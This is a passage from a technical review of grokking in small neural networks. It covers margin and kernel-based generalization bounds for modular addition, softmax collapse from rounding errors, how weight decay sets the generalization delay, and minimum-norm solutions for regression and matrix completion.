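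The two thresholds are far apart. For $p=97$ and a training set that contains all the triples for 1,882 pairs, the theorem rules out fitting arbitrary labels with fewer than about 630 hidden units, but it guarantees success with 99% probability only above 1.1 million units. The theorem shows that memorizing within the kernel regime is possible in principle, while the claim that networks of ordinary width do so is based on measurements.

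### Squared loss and accuracy

The kernel bound does not rule out high accuracy, because predictions can be correct even when the squared loss is high. Suppose that for some pair modulo 97 the right answer scores 0.6 and each of the 96 wrong answers scores either 0.5 or −0.5. The prediction is correct, but the scores for the wrong answers are so large in total that even after the best rescaling, the squared loss is 98.5% of what a constant zero would give.

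Mohamadi and colleagues conjectured that a similar limit holds for accuracy, but this still seems to be unproven. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved a lower bound on classification error for every learning method that treats the answers symmetrically, including networks that learn features. However, the bound implies only that these methods need on the order of $p$ examples. With far fewer, most answers never occur in the training set, and a symmetric method has no basis for choosing among them.

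The early solution provably generalizes badly when measured by squared error. Experiments strongly support the same claim for accuracy, but it has not been proved. The missing proof matters more for networks trained with cross-entropy, because that loss falls as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, even if the wrong answers don't score zero.

### What a large margin buys

To measure the size of the weights, Mohamadi and colleagues used the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the absolute value of the largest single weight. The network has degree 3, so its normalized margin is the raw margin divided by the cube of this norm. Their Theorem 4.5 concerns networks whose width is at least $8p$ and grows in proportion to $p$. With high probability over the choice of training pairs, every network that fits them with a normalized margin of order $p$ has a test error of at most

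$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Margins of that order exist, because a network of $8p$ Fourier units with no weight above 1 gives every right answer a lead of $p$.

The proof adds random noise to all the weights and asks how much of it the predictions survive. It relies on a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of generalization bound under which weights that tolerate more noise need fewer examples. Let $r$ be the largest weight, $h$ the width and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The network has $3hp$ weights, and the bound on the test error is roughly

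$$\sqrt{\frac{hp\,r^2}{\sigma^2 n}}.$$

When the noise is at least as large as the weights, it changes the scores by about $\sqrt h\,\sigma^3$. This is tolerable if it is less than the margin, which is about $p\,r^3$. Since $h$ is proportional to $p$, the largest tolerable $\sigma^2$ is about $p^{1/3}r^2$. The number of weights is of order $p^2$, and dividing it by $p^{1/3}$ gives the number of examples needed, which is of order $p^{5/3}$.

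A network can still work with noise larger than its weights because the useful contributions of its hidden units all point the same way and add up in proportion to $h$, while the noise partly cancels and grows only like $\sqrt h$.

Fourier features also have a much larger margin than memorization under the $L_\infty$ norm. A lookup table for 1,882 pairs modulo 97 needs 3,764 squared units, two for each pair. If no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, its margin is 8. The Fourier construction with the same number of units and the same limit on the weights has a margin of at least 388. Increasing a weight doesn't raise this norm until that weight becomes the largest in magnitude, so a large-margin solution uses all its weights, while a lookup unit leaves nearly all its input weights at zero.

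### Why the largest weight

Mohamadi and colleagues chose this norm because two results they cite connect it to Adam and AdamW. If AdamW with weight decay $\lambda$ converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. For linear models on separable data, Adam converges to the solution with the largest $L_\infty$ margin. The second result is conjectured to extend to homogeneous networks.

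They also chose their norm partly because it made results easier to prove, and they report difficulties with the Euclidean norm similar to those that led Morwani and colleagues to the $L_{2,3}$ norm. The two analyses of modular addition use different norms, and neither norm is the one that ordinary gradient descent favours.

### The numbers for p = 97

Ignoring constants and logarithms, $97^{5/3}$ is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table, which is close to what experimenters use. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains its networks modulo 97 on 1,882 pairs, or 20%, and reports that networks trained on larger fractions generalize without the characteristic delay.

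The agreement is not strong evidence, because the omitted constants could easily change the figure several times over. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at this size. Even if all the constants were 1, it would guarantee only an error of at most 47% for a network trained on 9,409 random pairs. To guarantee an error below 10% from fewer than $p^2$ examples, $p$ would have to exceed a million. The guarantee is this weak because $p^{5/3}$ is smaller than $p^2$ only by a factor of $p^{1/3}$, which is 4.6 for $p=97$.

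The theorem is valuable for its growth rate. In a 2023 workshop version of the work, *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues described the bound as the first for modular addition to improve on the trivial $p^2$. In the later experiments, networks trained on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs generalized for a range of values of $p$. For $p = 97$, that would be about 4,100 pairs, or 44% of the table. With that many training pairs, the kernel bound still leaves at least 97% of the squared loss on the unseen pairs.

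The regression form gives a larger separation. Any network that fits the training triples and whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has a low squared loss once $n$ is well above $p^2$, out of $p^3$ triples. Its classification error also goes to zero. For $p=97$, $p^2$ is 9,409 of the 912,673 triples, or about 1%. One pair with its answer carries as much information as $p$ triples, so $p^2$ triples correspond to about $p$ pairs. This suggests that classification needs fewer than $p^{5/3}$ pairs, though the two forms use different losses and different ways of sampling.

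### Later bounds

Huang and Li replaced the squared units with sine units, which build the periodicity into the network. They considered sums of $m$ numbers modulo $p$, with the same input weights for every position. Two hidden units are then enough for any fixed $m$. The first unit gives the number $s$ a weight of $2\pi s/p$, so its total input is the angle of the sum and its output is the sine of that angle. The second unit adds $\pi/(2m)$ to every weight, which shifts the total by a quarter turn, so its output is the cosine. A combination of the two gives the cosine score for each candidate answer.

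For a network of fixed width with sine units, any solution that fits the training data generalizes from about $p$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for symmetric methods, so it cannot be improved much for them. The argument counts parameters and does not use the margin. For width $d$, it requires about $dp$ examples, whether the units are sine, ReLU or power. If the width is proportional to $p$, this becomes about $p^2$, so any improvement has to come from the margin or some other property of the solution.

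Huang and Li also proved margin bounds that do not depend on the width. A sine never exceeds 1, so only the output weights can make the scores large. The normalized margin is therefore the margin divided by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer. If it stays above a constant, the error is at most about $p/\sqrt n$. For sums of two numbers this bound is uninformative, because it requires more than $p^2$ examples and only $p^2$ pairs exist. It becomes useful for longer sums, which have many more possible inputs.

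Their bound for ReLU networks is far weaker. Its leading factor is about 2,600 for $m=2$ and grows exponentially with $m$. They attribute the bound's weakness to the weights they used to show that a good solution exists, since trained ReLU networks reached much larger margins with fewer units.

A different analysis gives a smaller data requirement for squared units. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studied an early stage of feature learning in which each hidden unit climbs its own energy function. On the full table, the peaks of this function are single-frequency waves, and about $p\log p$ random pairs are enough for these waves to remain peaks. In networks trained with squared error, the fraction of the table needed for generalization fell roughly as the predicted $(\log p)/p$.

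The table lists these results for sums of two numbers, without constants.

| Result | Examples | For $p=97$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel: needed to halve the squared loss | about half of $p^2$ | 4,500 |
| Squared units, width proportional to $p$, large $L_\infty$ margin: sufficient | $p^{5/3}$ | 2,050 |
| Sine units, width at least $2p$, large margin: sufficient | $p^2$ | 9,409 |
| Sine units, fixed width, any solution that fits: sufficient | $p$ | 97 |
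| Squared units: sufficient to keep single-frequency peaks | $p\log p$ | 440 |

The smallest data requirements come from arguments that do not involve the margin. A large margin provably reduces the data that wide networks need on this task, but these results do not show that it is the best explanation of how little they need.

Huang and Li also measured margins, in wide networks trained on modular addition with the Muon optimizer and different amounts of weight decay. They used the margin that 99.5% of the training examples exceed, because a few outliers often determine the minimum. Up to a point, more weight decay led to larger normalized margins and higher test accuracy. Beyond that point, the networks no longer fitted their training data. Weight decay also changed the margin and the accuracy together in the simulation by Wei and colleagues.

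### How much the kernel changes

Mohamadi and colleagues measured how far the NTK had moved from its starting value and found that the change was orders of magnitude larger after fitting than before. To keep the computation manageable, they used only one of the network's $p$ outputs and, in the regression form, a sample of 20,000 data points. A one-layer transformer trained on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs showed the same pattern.

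The measure is sensitive to the scale of the weights as well as to the features. Doubling all the weights of this network multiplies its NTK by 16 without changing any feature, and under cross-entropy the weights can keep growing after the network has fitted the data. Part of the late change could therefore come from weight growth alone.

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with squared error on half of the addition table modulo 97. They averaged its neural tangent kernel over pairs with the same answer and normalized the result to remove the overall scale. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, a periodic pattern in this kernel became stronger, although training accuracy was flat for much of that time. The kernel's leading eigenvectors, the patterns it weights most heavily, became waves over the answers.

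Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tracked which patterns dominate the kernel of a network with squared units learning addition modulo 29. Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors stood out in the trained network. The first block matched waves in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone, and this match was present before training. It is not evidence about addition, because these waves span the 56-dimensional space of all functions of $a$ alone or $b$ alone, apart from constants, and a scrambled table would give the same match.

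The second block matched waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$, which do depend on the true order of the numbers. The match was weak at the start, as expected from equivariance. It grew smoothly during training, and fastest around the time test accuracy began to rise.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, likewise found in a single run modulo 17 that the network's gradients changed direction substantially during grokking, so a description with frozen features became less accurate over long periods. But a changing NTK is not enough for generalization. Pracher and colleagues point to experiments on images in which the NTK changed considerably well before test accuracy improved.

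### Smaller starting weights

Mohamadi and colleagues then reduced the initialization scale. A network that starts with very small weights has to grow them considerably before it can fit the training pairs, which takes it out of the kernel regime. As the scale fell, the gap between the training and test curves narrowed and then disappeared, in both classification and regression.

With small starting weights, the network trained so slowly that it reached its final test accuracy later than with the standard scale. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing disappeared because the network no longer fitted the training data early.

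*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a ReLU network, trained with Adam on 70% of the pairs modulo 113. Larger starting weights moved training smoothly from steady learning to grokking. Under the paper's definition, grokking occurred above a starting-weight multiplier of about 0.4.

These experiments are consistent with the claim that early fitting in the kernel regime causes the delay. They do not test the role of the margin, since anything that makes the network learn features before it fits the data would remove the delay.

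### Does training reach a large margin?

The sample bounds apply to any solution with a large enough margin, but they don't establish whether training finds one. To address this, Mohamadi and colleagues apply Wei and colleagues' theorem about weak penalties to the $L_\infty$ norm. The theorem describes the global minimizer of the loss, which gradient descent may not find.

They also combine their bound with Lyu and Li's theorem to conclude that, with enough data, gradient descent without a penalty eventually generalizes. The two results don't fully support this conclusion. Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a KKT point, and only for the Euclidean norm. That norm favours a few large squared units, whereas a large $L_\infty$ margin requires nearly all the units to contribute, so training could end with a much smaller margin than the sample bound assumes.

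The experiments fill part of the gap. In classification, Mohamadi and colleagues used gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ penalty of strength $10^{-20}$. Such a penalty matters only once the gradient of the loss is similarly tiny. They divided each gradient by its length to keep the steps from shrinking, so that training reached this point in a reasonable time. After training, the largest weight did not grow with $p$. That is encouraging, but the theorem needs a normalized margin that grows in proportion to $p$, so the raw margins must grow as well.

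In regression they used a stronger penalty, $10^{-4}$, and again the largest weight stayed about the same for all $p$. Without the penalty, a small number of weights did grow with $p$, which they consider unimportant for the network's overall behaviour. The workshop version reports that plain gradient descent without any penalty also tended to maximize the margin, under both squared error and cross-entropy. However, they did not find that training led to the exact cosine weights Gromov wrote down.

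The outcome also depends on the learning rate, even when the training set size is fixed. Tian trained networks on addition modulo 127 with 3,225 pairs, which happens to be almost exactly $127^{5/3}$. With Adam at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the hidden units became Fourier features and the networks generalized. At 0.005, with the same amount of data, training reached a solution that did not generalize.

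## ReLU networks on modular addition, with and without weight decay

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues do not cover ReLU networks, but the experiment that motivated them used a two-layer ReLU network on modular addition. Changing the weight decay and the scale of the initial weights shifted the jump in test accuracy as the theory predicts. Without weight decay, the same network took extremely long to generalize. Other networks have generalized without weight decay in training runs of ordinary length, and recent work traces much of this discrepancy to rounding errors in the loss.

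### Weight decay and the starting scale

Lyu and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the pairs modulo 97, or about 3,760 sums. They used cross-entropy loss, a learning rate of 0.002, a weight decay of 0.0001 and full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. Only the first layer has biases, so the network is still homogeneous, and doubling all the weights and biases makes every score four times as large.

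Training accuracy reached 100% within about a million steps, while test accuracy stayed close to chance. After about ten million steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Time in the theory is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so the jump came at a time of about 20,000, or $2/\lambda$. By then, weight decay acting alone would have shrunk the weights to about a seventh of their starting size.

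Lyu and colleagues then multiplied the starting weights by factors $\alpha$ from 1 to 100. They set the initial output weights to zero so that the network's output started at zero, as the theory assumes. Larger factors delayed the jump. The leading term of the theory, $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$, predicts that a factor of 100 adds about 46,000 units of training time, or 23 million steps. This term is zero at the standard scale, $\alpha=1$, so it cannot predict the delay there.

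The jump came earlier with stronger weight decay. Above a small threshold, however, weight decay prevented the network from reducing its training loss, and training accuracy eventually collapsed. The theory does not describe this collapse, because it assumes that $\lambda$ goes to zero as the starting scale grows.

### The same network without weight decay

In another run, Lyu and colleagues set the weight decay to zero. With a constant learning rate, the loss would have fallen too slowly to show what happens late in training, so they divided the learning rate by the current loss. Adding up the learning rates gives the time gradient flow would need to reach the same point. The network fitted its training data early, but test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only between times $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$.

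A model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $e^{-w}$ shows why this takes so long. Gradient flow from $w=0$ gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=e^{-w},\qquad w(t)=\log(1+t).$$

Moving $w$ from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as moving it from 0 to 10. Similarly, once a network fits its data, its gradient shrinks along with its loss, so each increase in the margin slows the next. Lyu and Li proved that the norm of a homogeneous network of degree $L$ grows only as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, which is $\sqrt{\log t}$ for this network.

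The weights also approach their final direction slowly. For linear logistic regression, Lyu and colleagues cite a rate of $\log\log t/\log t$ for convergence to the max-margin solution. Ignoring constants, this is 0.19 at $t = 10^6$, 0.17 at $t = 10^7$ and still 0.02 at $t = 10^{100}$.

Training reaches these enormous times in far fewer steps. Late in training the loss falls roughly like $1/t$, so with the divided learning rate each step multiplies the elapsed time by a constant factor or more. Adam also keeps its steps from shrinking, because it divides each gradient by its recent size. Margins are easier to compare across training methods than times. A loss of $1/t$ corresponds to a raw margin of roughly $\log t$, so test accuracy rose while the margins grew from about 230 to about 23,000. Standard implementations of cross-entropy stop working correctly at far smaller margins.

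### Rounding errors that stop learning

Power and colleagues' network learned modular division without weight decay in about a million steps. Gromov also reported grokking without weight decay, as did Kumar and colleagues, but both used squared error, which does not keep falling as the scores grow. With cross-entropy and a small training set, networks without weight decay often fail to generalize at all. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute this failure to rounding.

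Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct class the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $m$ measures the lead of the correct class over all the wrong classes combined. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once $m$ exceeds about 16.6, the computed probability is therefore exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0 and the gradient for the correct class disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the limit at 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for a common 16-bit format.

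Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using AdamW with weight decay set to zero. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, softmax collapse began before test accuracy started to rise. With more data, test accuracy rose until the collapse began, and the collapse began earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. To test whether the missing gradient was the cause, they removed the gradient for the correct class from epoch 6,000 on in a network that was generalizing, and its test accuracy stopped improving. Learning also stopped when they replaced AdamW with gradient descent and divided each gradient by its length, so the effect is not specific to Adam.

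Once the network has fitted its training data, the updates point largely in the same direction as the existing weights, which makes the scores grow without changing any prediction. For the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights reached 0.9.

Large starting weights can cause the same problem from the beginning. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with starting weights 100 times the usual size. Nearly all the training examples collapsed early, and the network generalized further only after weight decay reduced the weights.

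### Two remedies

Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential function in softmax with

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge0,\\ 1/(1-x) & x<0.\end{cases}$$

If the correct class scores 1,000 and a wrong class scores −1,000, softmax makes the correct class $e^{2000}$ times as likely as the wrong one. StableMax makes it about a million times as likely, a ratio that 32-bit numbers can still handle. With StableMax, the network that had failed on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay. Its weight norm rose substantially as it grokked. Its output weights were concentrated on a few Fourier frequencies, so Fourier features can form without weight decay under cross-entropy too.

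The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp\mathcal L=\nabla\mathcal L-\frac{\theta^\top\nabla\mathcal L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta.$$

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On modular addition, training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time, and sooner than with the best weight decay setting.

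Dividing all the scores by 100,000 only delayed the collapse, because the network's scores grew and offset the division.

### Rounding and slow margin growth

Prieto and colleagues write that softmax collapse can end the margin maximization that Lyu and Li described, so the rounding account mostly supplements the slow-growth argument. Only the component of an update perpendicular to the weights can raise the normalized margin, and this component shrinks exponentially as the scores grow. In exact arithmetic, the weights would keep turning ever more slowly, but with rounding they stop.

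⊥Grad is consistent with this explanation, because the weights can keep changing direction when the scores grow more slowly. But the experiments track accuracy, weight norms and rounding errors, not normalized margins, so reaching full test accuracy in 400 steps does not show that the network is close to a max-margin solution.

In the experiments with more data, test accuracy began to rise before most examples reached a lead of 16.6, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' run without weight decay, it began to rise at raw margins of roughly 230. How large the margins must grow before a network generalizes evidently depends on the network, the optimizer and the amount of data, which limits what one can conclude from that run about other setups.

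⊥Grad also removed the delay without making the starting weights smaller. This result is hard to explain by the starting scale alone, because the kernel regime would last longer if nothing reduced a large starting norm. At ordinary starting scales, much of the delay may occur because the scores grow after the network has fitted its data.

### Loss spikes and the role of Adam

Rounding can also restart training in a stalled network. When networks train for a long time with Adam and no weight decay, their loss sometimes stays near zero and then suddenly spikes, a pattern called a slingshot. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced these spikes to softmax collapse.

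The gradients for all classes should add up to zero. After the collapse, the gradient for the correct class is missing, but small gradients for the wrong classes remain and push the output weights for all classes in the same direction. This shift and the average activity of the last hidden layer reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially, whereas gradient-flow theory predicts logarithmic growth. Eventually the lead of some examples falls below the limit again and their gradients return. Adam has adapted to tiny gradients by then, so it takes a step typically about 50 times larger than the one before.

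Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes. On modular division, test accuracy jumped at each spike. Power and colleagues' run without weight decay used the same task and optimizer, so spikes may have helped that network generalize. If so, that run is not evidence for a slow, steady drift towards a larger margin.

Barron and colleagues eliminated the spikes by rewriting the loss formula so that the computer never adds $e^{-m}$ to 1 before computing the gradient. For a network trained on $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy reached 85% with the rewritten loss, whereas with the standard loss it reached 61% and then fell to 23% after a spike. Spikes are therefore not necessary for generalization without weight decay, and they can do harm. Barron and colleagues argue that spikes can help in networks with layer normalization, which rescales the values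 inside the network. There, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the scores, which makes later steps smaller relative to the weights, much like lowering the learning rate.

With weight decay, the repaired loss also shows where AdamW stops. AdamW divides each gradient $g_i$ by its recent size plus a small constant $\epsilon$, and applies weight decay separately. When the weights no longer change,

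$$\frac{g_i}{|g_i|+\epsilon}+\lambda\theta_i=0.$$

If $\lambda|\theta_i|$ is small, this gives $g_i\approx-\epsilon\lambda\theta_i$, which is the condition for a stationary point of the loss plus a Euclidean penalty of strength $\epsilon\lambda$. With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a weight decay of 1 therefore acts like a penalty of strength $10^{-8}$. This is the weak-penalty setting of the theorem by Wei and colleagues.

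If $\epsilon$ is zero, the same equation requires every weight with a nonzero gradient to have absolute value $1/\lambda$. This matches the $L_\infty$ norm that Mohamadi and colleagues used for AdamW. The choice of $\epsilon$ can therefore change which norm defines the margin that AdamW favours.

The gradients shrink like $e^{-m}$, so the balance implies that the lead $m$ levels off near $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Barron and colleagues confirmed this on addition modulo 31. For $\epsilon$ equal to $10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, the lead ended at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, and test accuracy averaged 100%, 99.6% and 99.0%, so doubling the lead did not improve accuracy. Without weight decay, the lead kept rising past these values.

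With weight decay, the same comparison gave 94 to 97% test accuracy for the standard 32-bit loss and 96 to 97% for StableMax. Softmax collapse therefore lowered test accuracy much less than in the runs without weight decay.

### How the delay depends on weight decay

In theory, the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay $\lambda$. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* derives a delay proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps for a linear model trained by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\beta$, which carries part of each step over to the next.

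The prediction worked well in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, which trained a network with four hidden layers on addition modulo 97 using gradient descent with momentum. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the mean delay from 220,000 to 25,300 steps, and the product of weight decay and delay stayed between 22 and 26. With a weight decay of 0.00001, the network did not generalize within 400,000 steps. The same rule predicts a delay of over two million steps in that case, so the run was too short to show whether such weak weight decay prevents generalization. At 0.002, only twice the best value, the network could not fit its training data.

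Results are less regular with AdamW, which the same study also used to train one-layer transformers. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained four-layer transformers on half the addition table modulo 97. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep for a fully connected network. The last column of the table gives the exponent $\nu$ when delay scales as $\lambda^{-\nu}$, which the theory predicts to be 1.

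| Source | Network | Weight decay | Delay or time to generalize | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Fully connected, momentum | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 220,000 to 25,300 steps | 0.94 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 0.5 | 202,700 to 35,300 steps | 1.1 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Transformer, AdamW | 0.5 to 5 | 35,300 to 24,000 steps | 0.2 |
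| Truong and colleagues | Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 to 2 | Many settings | 1.26 (fitted) |
| Verma | Transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 2 | 1,090 to 83 epochs | 0.76 (fitted) |
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* | Fully connected, AdamW | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10,100 to 2,300 steps | 0.64 |

More weight decay generally shortens the delay before grokking, but under AdamW the exponent relating the two varies widely, partly because the studies measure time differently. Verma and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* count from the start of training, which includes the time needed to fit the training data. If weight decay does not shorten the fitting time, including it lowers the exponent.

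Chance accounts for another part. In the transformer sweep, with three runs per setting, the mean delay rose from 35,300 steps at a weight decay of 0.5 to 65,300 at 2, then fell to 24,000 at 5. Five later runs at a weight decay of 5 averaged 50,800 steps, with a standard deviation of 38,700, so there is no clear trend above 0.5.

Too much weight decay also causes collapse under AdamW, though the threshold differs between studies. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the weights shrank to almost nothing at a weight decay of 0.3 and above, and test accuracy stayed at about 1%. Verma's transformers collapsed at 10. The two values are not directly comparable, because AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate was ten times higher in the runs that collapsed at 0.3.

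At the lower end, Verma estimated that grokking becomes likely at a weight decay of about 0.016. If the delay before generalization grows as weight decay gets weaker, any training run of fixed length will produce such a threshold. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model that generalizes late even without weight decay. In this model, regularization changes the delay or determines whether it can reach a given test performance.

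### A formula for the delay under AdamW

Truong and colleagues fitted a formula that resembles the one for gradient flow. Written with the norm of the weights, the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalizing is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{fit}}\|}{\|\theta_*\|},$$

where $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ are the weights when the network first fits its training data, and $\|\theta_*\|$ is the norm at which it generalizes. If weight decay acted alone, $\kappa$ would be 1. In one-layer transformers it was about 0.24, so the norm fell roughly four times more slowly than that.

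Truong and colleagues chose $\kappa$ and the final norm from runs at one setting, then predicted the delay in 26 runs at other settings. The delays varied by a factor of 41, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. Such predictions are useful for planning experiments, but $\kappa$ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across architectures, and the researchers could not derive it from Adam's settings.

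Ordinary gradient descent shows a similar slowdown. In one run of *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the typical size of a weight fell from 0.209 to 0.0225 before the network generalized. With that run's learning rate, momentum and weight decay, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights this much in about 7,400 steps, but the delay was 26,000 steps. The gradient of the loss counteracts weight decay, which keeps the training answers correct.

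*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) turns this opposition into a simple model of margin growth. Weight decay of strength $\omega$ shrinks the margin on new examples, while the corrections that keep the training loss near zero raise it. If the corrections are proportional to $\omega$, the margin follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\omega(m_\infty-m),\qquad m(t)=m_\infty\left(1-e^{-\omega t}\right),$$

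starting from zero. The network generalizes when $m$ reaches a threshold, at a time proportional to $1/\omega$. The model gives the right kind of delay, but it assumes from the outset that the corrections improve the margin on new examples.

### The norm of the weights or the size of the scores

A formula based on a critical norm appears to support the weight-norm account, and in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, five networks of the same width did generalize at similar norms, with a typical weight size of 0.016 to 0.025. But the time they took to generalize depended on more than weight decay. With the same weight decay, a network with ReLU units took 180,000 steps, while one with GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU, took 54,000.

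Truong and colleagues also intervened as soon as a transformer had fitted its training data. They either froze the weight norm or removed weight decay in six runs, and none of these networks generalized, while all three unchanged networks did. The weight vector turned by only about 12 degrees in the six runs, compared with about 48 degrees in networks that generalized. The kernel-regime argument predicts such a link between the norm shrinking and the weight vector turning.

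Freezing the norm does not always prevent generalization, though. ⊥Grad also removes growth along the weights, and its networks generalize quickly. The outcomes probably differ partly because Truong and colleagues froze the norm only after the network had fitted its data, when its scores may already have been large.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the weight norm from that of the size of the scores. Truong trained a network with GELU units on 40% of the addition table and held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step. Raising the norm by 15% increased the median time to generalization from 1,775 to 6,050 steps for addition modulo 97. Truong then kept the higher norm but divided the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Returning the scores to their original size in this way removed 89% of the added time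 for addition modulo 97 and 83% for addition modulo 59. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

The experiment shows that, under cross-entropy, the norm affects the delay mainly through the size of the scores. It does not show whether large scores cause the delay by weakening the gradients or by keeping the network in the kernel regime. By Kumar and colleagues' argument, dividing the output also makes training less lazy, so both explanations predict that dividing it shortens the delay.

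Under squared error, the same increase in the norm made the network take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long to generalize, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. The training targets fixed the size of the scores, so dividing by a constant hardly changed their size. The norm must therefore affect the delay in some other way under this loss.

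## Regression tasks: small norm in place of large margin

Under squared error, training stops increasing the margin once the outputs match their fixed targets. Regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of choosing between classes, has no margin, but networks can still generalize late on regression tasks. Lyu and colleagues explain this with the norm of the weights instead of the margin. In their account, weight decay moves the network late in training towards the smallest-norm weights that fit the data. Later work extended this idea well beyond their setting, but Kumar and colleagues found a regression task on which a network generalizes late while its norm grows.

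### From inequalities to equations

The max-margin problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The regression version replaces the inequalities with equations:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta;x_i)=y_i\ \text{for all } i.$$

A KKT point again has the form $\theta=\sum_i\mu_i\nabla f(\theta;x_i)$. The multipliers $\mu_i$ can have either sign, because an output can miss its target in either direction. Every example can have a nonzero multiplier, whereas in classification only the examples with the smallest margin can. The norm of the weights also matters more, because rescaling them changes the network's predicted values.

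Minimizing the norm and maximizing the margin are closely related problems when a classifier trains on squared error. Suppose the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. A network of degree $L$ that fits these targets exactly has a margin of 1 on every training example, so its normalized margin is $1/\|\theta\|^L$. Among the networks that fit exactly, the one with the smallest norm therefore has the largest normalized margin. A network that gives wrong answers unequal scores might have a larger normalized margin. But on the full modular addition table, the max-margin network gives all wrong answers the same score, so squared error and cross-entropy favor similar solutions.

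The regression theorems of Lyu and colleagues closely follow their classification theorems, with the same assumptions about the network, the starting weights and the weight decay. Until shortly before time $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$, the network's outputs are those of kernel regression, the linear model on the starting NTK features that fits the data with the smallest coefficients. At some moment soon after that time, the weights are close to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. The timing is simpler than in classification because the outputs stop growing once they fit the data, whereas in classification growing margins could end the kernel regime early.

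### Filling in a matrix

Lyu and colleagues applied these theorems to matrix completion, where a model is given some entries of a matrix and has to predict the rest. The task has no unique answer without an assumption about the matrix, usually that it has low rank. This means that all its rows are combinations of a few rows.

They represent a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix as

$$W=UU^\top-VV^\top,$$

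where $U$ and $V$ are $d\times d$ matrices of weights. The input is a position $(i,j)$ and the output is the entry $W_{ij}$, so this is a smooth homogeneous network of degree 2. If $U$ and $V$ were diagonal, the diagonal entries of $W$ would be the same differences of squares as in the diagonal network for sparse classification.

Training starts with both $U$ and $V$ equal to $\alpha$ times the identity matrix, so $W$ starts at zero. At initialization, a small change to the weight $U_{ij}$ affects only the entry $W_{ij}$ and its mirror image $W_{ji}$, and the same holds for $V$. The NTK similarity between two entries that are not mirror images is therefore zero, so fitting one does not affect the other. In the kernel regime, the network fits the observed entries and their mirror images, and predicts 0 everywhere else.

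The late solution treats the matrix as a whole. For a given $W$, the smallest possible value of $\|U\|^2+\|V\|^2$ is the nuclear norm of $W$, the sum of its singular values. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a small nuclear norm favors low rank just as a small $L^1$ norm favors few nonzero weights. Given on the order of $d\log^2 d$ random entries, minimizing the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix with very small error.

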